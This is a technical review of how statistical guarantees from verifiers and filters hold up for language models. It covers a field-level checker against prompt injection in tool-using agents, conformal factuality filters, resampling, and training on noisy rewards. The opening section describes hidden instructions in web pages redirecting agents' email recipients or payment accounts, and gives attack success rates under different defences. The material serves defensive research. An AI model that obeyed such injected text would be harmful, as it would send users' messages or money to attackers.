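A certificate that limits the error rate across all accepted verdicts still allows a much higher rate in a small group of them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this for agents that use tools such as email and payments. A web page or message can contain hidden instructions that change what the agent does. It is usually fine for outside text to influence an email's body, but not its recipient.

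The system is a verifier that scores each field of a tool call for signs of outside influence and blocks fields with high scores. A violation is a field that the system allows through even though outside text has changed it against the user's wishes.

If a group makes up a share *p* of all fields, an overall violation rate of α permits a rate of up to α/*p* within the group. Target fields, which set a recipient or account, made up about 12% of all fields in the study, so an overall limit of 1% would permit violations in up to about 8% of them. In one of the study's benchmarks, a system calibrated to a 10% overall limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

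Setting a separate threshold for each kind of field solves this if each kind has enough examples. Rahman and colleagues apply conformal risk control to each kind separately. Even with no observed violations, a group with *n* calibration fields cannot meet the method's condition for a target below 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% target therefore requires at least 99 fields, and a 1% bound at 95% confidence requires 299.

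Each model had enough target fields for calibration (145 to 531), but no calibration set had more than 22 fields containing credentials, such as passwords. The lowest violation rate that could be certified for credentials alone averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped credentials with targets and commands and certified the whole group at 1%. They observed no credential violations, but the group certificate still allows a rate much higher than 1% among credentials alone.

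The stricter control blocked much more legitimate activity. The table compares it with a simpler defence that uses one threshold for all fields. The figures are averages over six models. A task counts as completed if it would still succeed after the system rejected every flagged call.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
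| PACT-style check of each field | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% |
| A threshold for each kind of field | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% |

Restoring a flagged field to a trusted value, instead of rejecting the call, raised the last figure to 25.2%. Both figures come from recorded runs, so they don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

The certified rate in this study is measured over all fields of a kind, including those the system blocks and those nobody attacks. In the benchmarks, attackers had targeted most of the recipient and account fields. If attackers targeted only 1% of these fields in real use, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. A security team would need the separate certificate that Rahman and colleagues describe for attacked fields, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

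A similar problem arises with easy and hard questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice science questions and found that a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed moderately. Their alternative sets thresholds for narrow groups, such as hard questions in one subject, and falls back on broader groups when a narrow one has no certificate or its threshold rejects the case. It leaves out groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples.

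With the two stronger models, the group thresholds stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of these models abstained on everything, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in some groups. Splitting by difficulty brought the errors under control on the easier benchmark. Without it, violations returned to 11%, the same as with a single threshold.

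Salem and colleagues also point out that a fallback system loses its exact guarantee unless each level has its own calibration data. The broader threshold applies only to cases that the narrower ones leave unanswered, and those cases depend on thresholds chosen from the same labels. *Trust or Escalate* appears to have this problem, because each judge is calibrated on the cases that earlier judges left over. The effect seems to have been small there, given its success rates of 90% to 91%.

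### Inputs unlike the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the inputs seen in use come from the same distribution. If 5% of accepted verdicts come from a kind of input missing from calibration and are all wrong, a 5% error rate on the rest becomes 9.75% overall. The certificate does not limit how many such inputs arrive or how many of them get high scores.

The assumption can fail badly. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target. Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold during use, based on feedback on the accepted outputs, but this failed on the same 14 transfers at every adjustment speed tested.

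Milder changes sometimes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from some chat models and tested it on answers from others, keeping the same judges and the same source of questions. It still met the target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at an 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, and many of the pages returned were different. With the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed within the target on both datasets they checked, and coverage changed by at most six percentage points.

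These results are encouraging for those changes, but the certificate still doesn't cover them. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires recalibration, which means collecting new labels. The new threshold may also be much less useful than the old one. When attackers in Rahman and colleagues' tests stopped copying their text word for word, recalibration reduced violations in target fields to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

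## Guarantees for answers made of many claims

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and rejecting all of it because of one false claim discards the true ones too. A system can instead delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest. A low error rate per claim isn't enough, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If 20 claims each have an independent 5% chance of being false, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are true.

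### Conformal factuality

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a filter that limits the share of answers containing a false claim. A language model splits an answer into claims, and a scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true. The filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and the language model merges the rest back into prose.

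To set the threshold, people label every claim in a calibration set of answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. The lowest safe threshold is just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. When a false claim has a high score, the threshold can remove most of the answer.

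With *n* calibration answers and a target error rate of α, the method sorts these thresholds and uses the *k*-th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

For 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, *k* is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. At the 90th smallest threshold, 90 of the calibration answers keep only true claims, and the other nine still contain at least one false claim.

A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it. If the answer comes from the same distribution as the calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the filter leaves only true claims. In general,

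$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \Pr(\text{every kept claim is true})\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee holds for any scorer, even one that assigns scores at random. A poor scorer just makes the filter delete more true claims.

This guarantee limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets, which is too weak for a performance envelope. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, about 6% of calibration sets would produce a filter with a true error rate above 15%. Using the 95th smallest threshold instead of the 90th would give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, but the filter would delete more claims.

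Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets: biographies (FActScore), questions from Google searches (Natural Questions) and competition maths (MATH). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. Their best practical score was the number of times a claim reappeared in five other answers to the same question. On the biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter deleted a birth date and three supposed award nominations but kept the outline of his career.

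### Reasoning steps that depend on earlier steps

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. In one maths solution, the original filter deleted a step that calculated a slope but kept the next step, which set that slope equal to another. Every remaining step was true, but a reader couldn't follow the argument.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each kept claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. At each threshold, the filter removes the risky claims and then every claim that depends on them. Calibration works as before, except that a threshold is safe for an answer only if the remaining claims form a sound argument.

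On MATH, this method kept close to 80% of claims while 90% of answers were coherent and correct. Applying the original filter and then deleting unsupported steps also gave coherent answers, but it exceeded the target, so it removed more than necessary.

The lower limit on the share of sound answers holds even if the graphs are inaccurate, as long as people judge the remaining arguments directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues saved effort by labelling individual claims and relying on the graphs to combine the labels. Filters calibrated this way met their targets on MATH when people judged whole arguments. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, the filters missed some targets, and the researchers had no direct judgements of whole arguments to help explain why. GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense, since most facts about a person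 don't depend on each other.

An output can be free of errors but not include the final answer. At a 10% error target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. But the coherent fragments were much better starting points for the model. At a 5% target, asking the model to complete them cut its error rate from 28% to 10%, while using fragments from the original filter cut it only to 26%.

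*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole answers from a calibrated high-confidence region instead of filtering out claims afterwards. It reports that its outputs are more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depend heavily on each other.

### Empty answers satisfy the guarantee

An answer with no claims left contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. The guarantee needs this convention, because otherwise some answers would have no safe threshold. The share of successes is therefore

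$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{empty})+\Pr(\text{not empty})\times\Pr(\text{all claims true}\mid\text{not empty})$$

A filter can meet a strict target mostly by returning nothing. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how often this happens with agents that decide when to search for more evidence. They tested GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions from each of three datasets, repeatedly splitting the questions in half for calibration and testing. The table shows results at a 95% target.

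| Model and dataset | Fully supported without filter | Non-empty after filter | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 21% | 12% | 91% |
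| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Conformal factuality limits the error rate across all questions, including those that get an empty answer, so the rate among answered questions can be higher. On Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna's filtered outputs satisfied the guarantee about 98% of the time because 83% of them were empty. Only about 15% of questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer, down from 65% without the filter. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% that the target seems to imply.

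The small calibration sets make these results look somewhat worse than necessary. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 thresholds, which a single odd answer can determine. A larger set would give a more stable threshold and might keep more answers. The labels are also a weakness, because each model family judged whether its own claims were supported.

### Entailment models against larger scorers

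*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of these filters on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes its answer from retrieved reference documents. The test used biographies of 601 people with their Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 maths problems with background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano, and about 1,000 search questions with the passages that answer them. Every reference contained what the model needed, so an empty answer was a failure of the system.

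They compared two kinds of scorer. Entailment-based scorers compare a claim either with the whole reference document or with each of its sentences, combining the sentence-level results. Model-confidence scorers are language models prompted to rate a claim. These models came from four open families and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters.

Alongside the usual measures, Chen and colleagues used four that account for lost content:

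- **Non-empty rate:** the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous factuality:** the share of non-empty answers whose claims are all true.
- **Sufficient correctness:** the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness:** the same measure, restricted to answers that were sufficient before filtering.

The last measure separates damage done by the filter from weaknesses in the original answer. Chen and colleagues observe that it is always at least as high as plain sufficient correctness, but only because their formula divides the same number of sufficient answers by a smaller total.

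At strict targets, every scorer kept only a small share of the true claims. Larger language models weren't reliably better scorers. Llama models improved with size, but Qwen3-0.6B did as well as Qwen3-32B on all three datasets when judged by sufficient correctness. Asking for a numerical score instead of yes or no helped, as did averaging five responses. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or highlight evidence didn't consistently help.

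On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters that read the whole document matched or beat the model-confidence scorers. The result held only partly for maths, where the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. An entailment model has an advantage when the reference states the facts directly, but many correct steps in a maths solution need calculation, and the background text doesn't contain their results.

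Chen and colleagues report a more than 100-fold saving in computation. Their estimates for a single call are smaller, at about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold compared with Qwen3-8B. Averaging five responses from gpt-oss-20b would raise its ratio to about 147, which may explain the larger figure. Even a 29-fold saving matters when a system has to score every claim in every answer.

GPT-5 nano supplied the labels for all of these results. Chen and colleagues checked it against two graduate students on 200 claims from the biographies. It agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. GPT-5 nano seems about as good a labeller as one student, but disagreement on about a quarter of claims is a weak basis for a 95% guarantee of truth. The filter controls the share of answers with a claim that GPT-5 nano would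 reject. The comparison with the students did not cover maths or search questions.

### When calibration answers differ from those in use

Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on the 50 GPT-4 examples per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied them to answers from small open models. The share of answers without a false claim often fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on maths. Filters calibrated on 50 answers from the model whose answers they filtered stayed much closer to the target.

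With Qwen3-4B, some entailment-based scorers still met the target after the change, but they kept few true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, they no longer met the target, so their apparent robustness wasn't a general property of entailment models.

GPT-4 had answered from memory and people had labelled its claims, whereas the open models had reference documents and GPT-5 nano labelled their claims. The results show that borrowed calibration data can be unsafe, but not whether the change of model, the reference documents or the labelling caused the failure.

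A second test added distractors, which are plausible false claims. GPT-5 nano created them by rewriting true claims, for example changing the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney, and kept only those it rated as claims a language model might plausibly produce. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors and left the calibration answers unchanged. The share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply as the number of distractors rose.

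A large drop is unsurprising when a guarantee covers whole answers. If a filter keeps five claims per answer and each has an independent 10% chance of being a distractor that the scorer missed, only 59% of answers are free of distractors. The test is also harsh by design, since it uses false claims selected for their plausibility. It measures what happens when such claims become common, but doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

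Chen and colleagues then added distractors to the calibration answers too, keeping the rate in the test answers at 25%. The filter still missed its target when the calibration rate was 10%. It met the target again at 25%, but many more answers came out empty, especially in maths. The scorers couldn't tell distractors from true claims well enough, so any threshold strict enough to meet the target deleted most of both.

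The theorem is sound. As this recovery shows, the promised share of outputs contains no false claims once the calibration answers resemble the test answers. The earlier tests violated the theorem's assumption that both come from the same distribution. Empty answers are a separate problem because they occur even when that assumption holds and the guarantee works as stated. Better calibration data can restore the guarantee, but making the output more useful at the same target requires a better scorer or a better original answer.

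### Thresholds that adapt to the question

Even without any shift, one threshold can be too lenient for some topics and too strict for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold for answers on eight topics, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. With Gemma 3 12B, the actual share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

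To fix this, they predict from the question how strict the threshold should be. A small network learns to do this from one set of labelled answers, and they divide each claim's score by the network's prediction. They then use a separate calibration set to set a single threshold for the rescaled scores, so the overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. The average gap between a topic's result and the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9.

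This made the filter fairer across topics but no more useful. With Mistral 7B, the original filter deleted 82.2% of correct claims and the adaptive one deleted 82.0%. The guarantee still holds only on average over all questions, so it does not cover the results measured for each topic.

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept far more claims. They combined the scores of three language models and calibrated a separate threshold for each group of answers. They also changed the filter's stopping rule. The filter ranks claims by estimated probability of truth, multiplies the probabilities from the top down, and stops before the product falls below the threshold. The product estimates the probability that all the kept claims are true, which is what the guarantee concerns. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the running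 products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims.

At a 90% target on medical questions, the original filter kept 2% of claims and the new one kept 50%. On ExpertQA, where entailment models and judges performed close to chance in earlier sections, the original filter kept 13% and the new one kept 15%. Some of the improvement comes from combining models to score the claims, since a single model kept fewer of them.

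Noh and colleagues also tested the filter on harder medical answers than those used to calibrate it. They then tried to correct for the difference by resampling the calibration set to resemble the harder answers in features such as length and the consistency of repeated responses. This requires no labels for the harder answers. The table shows the results at a 90% target, with answers grouped by their risk of false claims.

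| Risk group | Free of false claims, uncorrected | Claims kept | Free of false claims, resampled | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 57% | 93% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 55% | 94% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 39% | 89% | 38% |

The correction brought the results to or near the target, though at an 80% target two of the three groups still fell short. Noh and colleagues call the retention comparable, which is too generous, because the low- and medium-risk groups lost between two fifths and half of the claims they had kept before the correction.

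A change in the mix of inputs doesn't always push the average result below the target. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) compared a standard conformal method with an adaptive one in a hallucination-detection test. Both roughly tracked their targets as the mix changed, but the standard method's results varied more.

Resampling assumes that answers with the same measured features are equally likely to contain false claims before and after the shift. Distractors break this assumption because they make claims false without necessarily changing an answer's length or scores. Reweighting the old calibration answers can't represent errors that those answers don't contain.

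## How verifier errors affect sampling, training and long answers

A verifier's acceptance rates describe single verdicts, but many systems depend on long series of verdicts. They sample answers repeatedly until one passes, train a model on thousands of verdicts, or check every claim in a report. The same acceptance rates can produce very different error rates for the whole system, depending on how it uses the verdicts.

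### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and the system draws new answers until the verifier accepts one. Here *p* is the base rate of the answers reaching the verifier, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, this is 80% when *p* is 0.3 and 33% when *p* is 0.05. Drawing more answers doesn't change these figures, because every draw has the same chances. It only makes it more likely that the system returns something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limit of *N* draws. If *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts a single draw, the probability of returning a correct answer is

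$$\frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The table applies this to the harder question, with *p* at 0.05.

| Draws allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | A correct answer is among the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 86% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 31% | 54% | 19% |
| 16 | 30% | 61% | 9% | 56% |
| 64 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 96% |

With 64 draws, the model almost certainly produces at least one correct answer, but the system still returns a wrong one two times out of three.

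The limit is easier to work with as odds. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9.5 here. The two verifiers compared earlier both had a Youden index of 0.75, but their ratios are 16 and 4.75, so an acceptance by the first is much more reliable.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the same limit through *J*. When nothing restricts how far the accepted answers may differ from the model's usual output, the share of them that are wrong is

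$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p\,J}{s}\right)$$

This falls linearly as *J* rises, but only if the acceptance rate *s* stays the same. Equal values of *J* give different results in the comparison above because *s* differs.

### Weak models, hard problems and the cost of a wrong answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each problem's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger test suite to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many programs they wrote.

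Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result on HumanEval, where the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues mostly report the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the FPR. Both results can be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

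The higher FPR for stronger models is partly due to the choice of threshold, at least for verifiers that give a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) accepted more wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so a team that changes the generator has to measure the tests' error rates again.

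Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were wrong more often when the system needed more attempts. The formula covers a single problem, for which the number of draws doesn't matter, but real workloads mix easy and hard problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, with the same verifier as before. With one draw per problem, most accepted answers come from the easy half, and 10% of accepted answers are wrong. This rises to 22% with up to four draws and 34% with unlimited draws, because the system eventually accepts an answer to every hard problem. An error rate measured on single draws therefore doesn't belong in the performance envelope of a system that resamples.

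Problems in real workloads vary this much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems Iyengar examined.

When a wrong answer does harm, stopping early can be better. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the score and a wrong one subtracts *c*. Another draw is worthwhile only if the share of accepted answers that are correct exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 4, that threshold is 80%, which the verifier in the example barely reaches when *p* is 0.3 and falls far below when *p* is 0.05. For a new problem *p* is unknown, but each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues found that with this penalty the best limit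 was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation carried no penalty.

False rejections usually matter less, because the system can sample another answer. Resampling doesn't help when the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, because the system then keeps sampling until it accepts a wrong one. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi suggests it could. Across eight answers to the same question, a rule-based checker's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the failures were unrelated and 1 means the checker failed on all eight or none. Differences in question difficulty may explain some of this correlation.

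False rejections also matter when a system gets only one attempt. Iyengar examined a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues in one attempt. Submitting only the fixes that a model-based verifier rated at 0.5 or higher reduced this to 25.1%. The agent fixed the most issues with no verifier when it had one attempt, with a lenient threshold when it had two, and with a stricter threshold when it had four or more.

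### Stricter thresholds and the acceptance curve

If the verifier gives a score, the system can raise the threshold to improve the ratio of TPR to FPR. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, starting from zero for both when the verifier accepts nothing. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this curve and the model's accuracy on a question completely determine how well resampling works. If *T*′(0) is the slope of the curve where it leaves zero, accuracy under ever stricter thresholds approaches

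$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p+(1-p)}$$

The slope measures how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. If the model is right 5% of the time, reaching 95% accuracy requires a slope of 361.

Best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* answers and returns the one with the highest score, approaches the same limit. If the curve bends only downwards, resampling until acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-*N* for the same average number of draws. However, its compute use is harder to control because the number of draws each question needs is unpredictable.

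A verifier's results with few samples say little about its results with many. For two samples, accuracy depends only on *p* and the verifier's AUC, the usual summary of how well it ranks answers:

$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,\text{AUC}$$

With many samples, only the answers a verifier scores highest matter, and two verifiers with the same AUC can differ in how well they judge those answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even when ROC curves are concave, the same accuracy with few samples can be followed by perfect accuracy or by no further improvement as samples are added. In their tests on school maths problems, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew.

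Forecasting can work better with labelled verdicts than with success rates alone. Iyengar estimated the error rates from 32 labelled answers per problem and used them to predict success with up to 8,192 draws. With a simulated verifier, the average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to early success rates. The advantage was small with real unit tests, and the fitted curve did better for best-of-*N* sampling with a coding agent, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3. The best-of-*N* result fits the theory, since a small sample contains few answers with top scores.

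### Training on verdicts

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to a question and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer receives an average reward equal to the verifier's true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong answer receives one equal to its false positive rate (FPR). The average advantage of being correct is therefore proportional to *J* = TPR − FPR.

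Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how accuracy on one question changes during training. Written in terms of the accuracy *p*, it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate, *s* is the share of answers the verifier accepts, and the square root is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so accuracy rises towards 100% when *J* is positive and falls towards zero when *J* is negative. When *J* is zero, accuracy doesn't change systematically. A model that never answers the question correctly can't improve, because *p* is then zero.

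Verifier errors still slow learning when *J* is positive. With a TPR of 0.95, an FPR of 0.10 and *p* at 0.3, the equation gives a learning speed about four fifths of that with a perfect verifier. False rejections also slow the last stage of training, so that doubling the training time eventually halves the remaining errors rather than cutting them to a quarter.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly flipping rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs have limited length, so a model that learns more slowly can end up worse. With *J* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

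The equation applies to a single question, so a high average *J* can hide questions on which training does harm. If *J* is 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and −0.2 on the rest, the average is still 0.6.

In this theory, training avoids the limit on sampling because it raises *p*, which makes the next round of accepted answers more reliable. If a model could learn to reproduce its accepted answers exactly, each round with the same verifier would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 9.5. Accuracy would rise from 30% to 80% after one round and 97% after two.

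But this assumes that the verifier's errors are independent each time it checks an answer. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every wrong answer that passes the first round will pass the second, and accuracy will stay at 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier. As the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model produces the original model's accepted answers in their original proportions, including the wrong ones. Persistent errors can therefore limit accuracy in a way that independent errors with the same TPR and FPR do not.

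### Random noise in the rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye studied fresh errors at a range of noise levels in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, first published in April 2026. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They randomly inverted the test results for all the answers to a problem, and redrew the errors each time the problem came up. Inverting a share *q* of the results makes *J* equal to 1 − 2*q*.

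With Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that score for noise rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The loss was much larger at 40% and above. This broadly agrees with the theory, since *J* is still 0.4 at 30% noise and reaches zero at 50%. But the experiment can't establish a safe noise level, because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

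The pattern of errors mattered even when the rate didn't change. Each noisy row below has 10% noise, so *J* is 0.8 throughout.

| Results inverted together | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers to a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers to a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
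| Each test result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Inverting a whole group reverses the direction of one update, and at 10% noise the other updates outweigh it. Inverting one answer's results changes how that answer compares with the others in its group and distorts the group's average and standard deviation. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the order of the last two rows means little, but both models did worse in those rows than in the two above.

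Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. These are single runs, and the two verifiers differed in the number and kind of errors they made.

Other experiments fit the *J* rule less well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions, close to its 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, though the rule predicts only slower learning. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, although *J* was zero, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model could complete more than half of the test questions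 from their opening words, so it had probably seen many of them in training. The random rewards did little for Llama models. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, evidence that training tolerates noise may not apply widely.

### Leaky test suites

Errors in real test suites are persistent, because an incorrect program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect in a study whose main tests he preregistered. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP problems, rewarding it in five runs for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and in five others for passing a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem. The setup was otherwise the same, and he used the larger suite to score all ten runs on new problems.

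On average, the weak tests did almost no harm. The model trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75, below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set beforehand as acceptable. But the share of false acceptances was 43.8 points higher on problems he had flagged as leaky before training than on others. The weak tests also inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, so a team watching the reward would have overestimated its model.

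Zhang found the leaky problems with little compute by drawing 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Across problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false acceptances later in training. An envelope for a test suite could use the same check to exclude leaky problems or give them a separate bound. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false acceptances.

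The average effect may be small partly because many of the "wrong" programs weren't wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that earned a reward and failed the larger suite, and confirmed real bugs in 48% of them, with an interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed because of faults or disputable requirements in the larger suite. When the study was repeated with two other small models, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%.

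The models also didn't appear to learn new ways of passing the weak tests. They already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and the share of these programs stayed flat in two of the three models and fell in the third. This is roughly what the theory of persistent errors predicts, since accepted programs earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong. Zhang's evidence covers small models, short problems and mostly 400 training steps, so it doesn't rule out an increase in that share in longer runs or with more capable models.

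Errors can do more damage when they match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself tended to give. Average maths accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

### Rule-based and model-based checkers

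Rule-based checkers also persistently reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used maths checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. They accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

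These checkers have a high *J*, so the theory predicts that training will still work, and it did. But the false rejections reduced the gains from training. Using a small language model to recheck rejected answers raised the trained model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Training for longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

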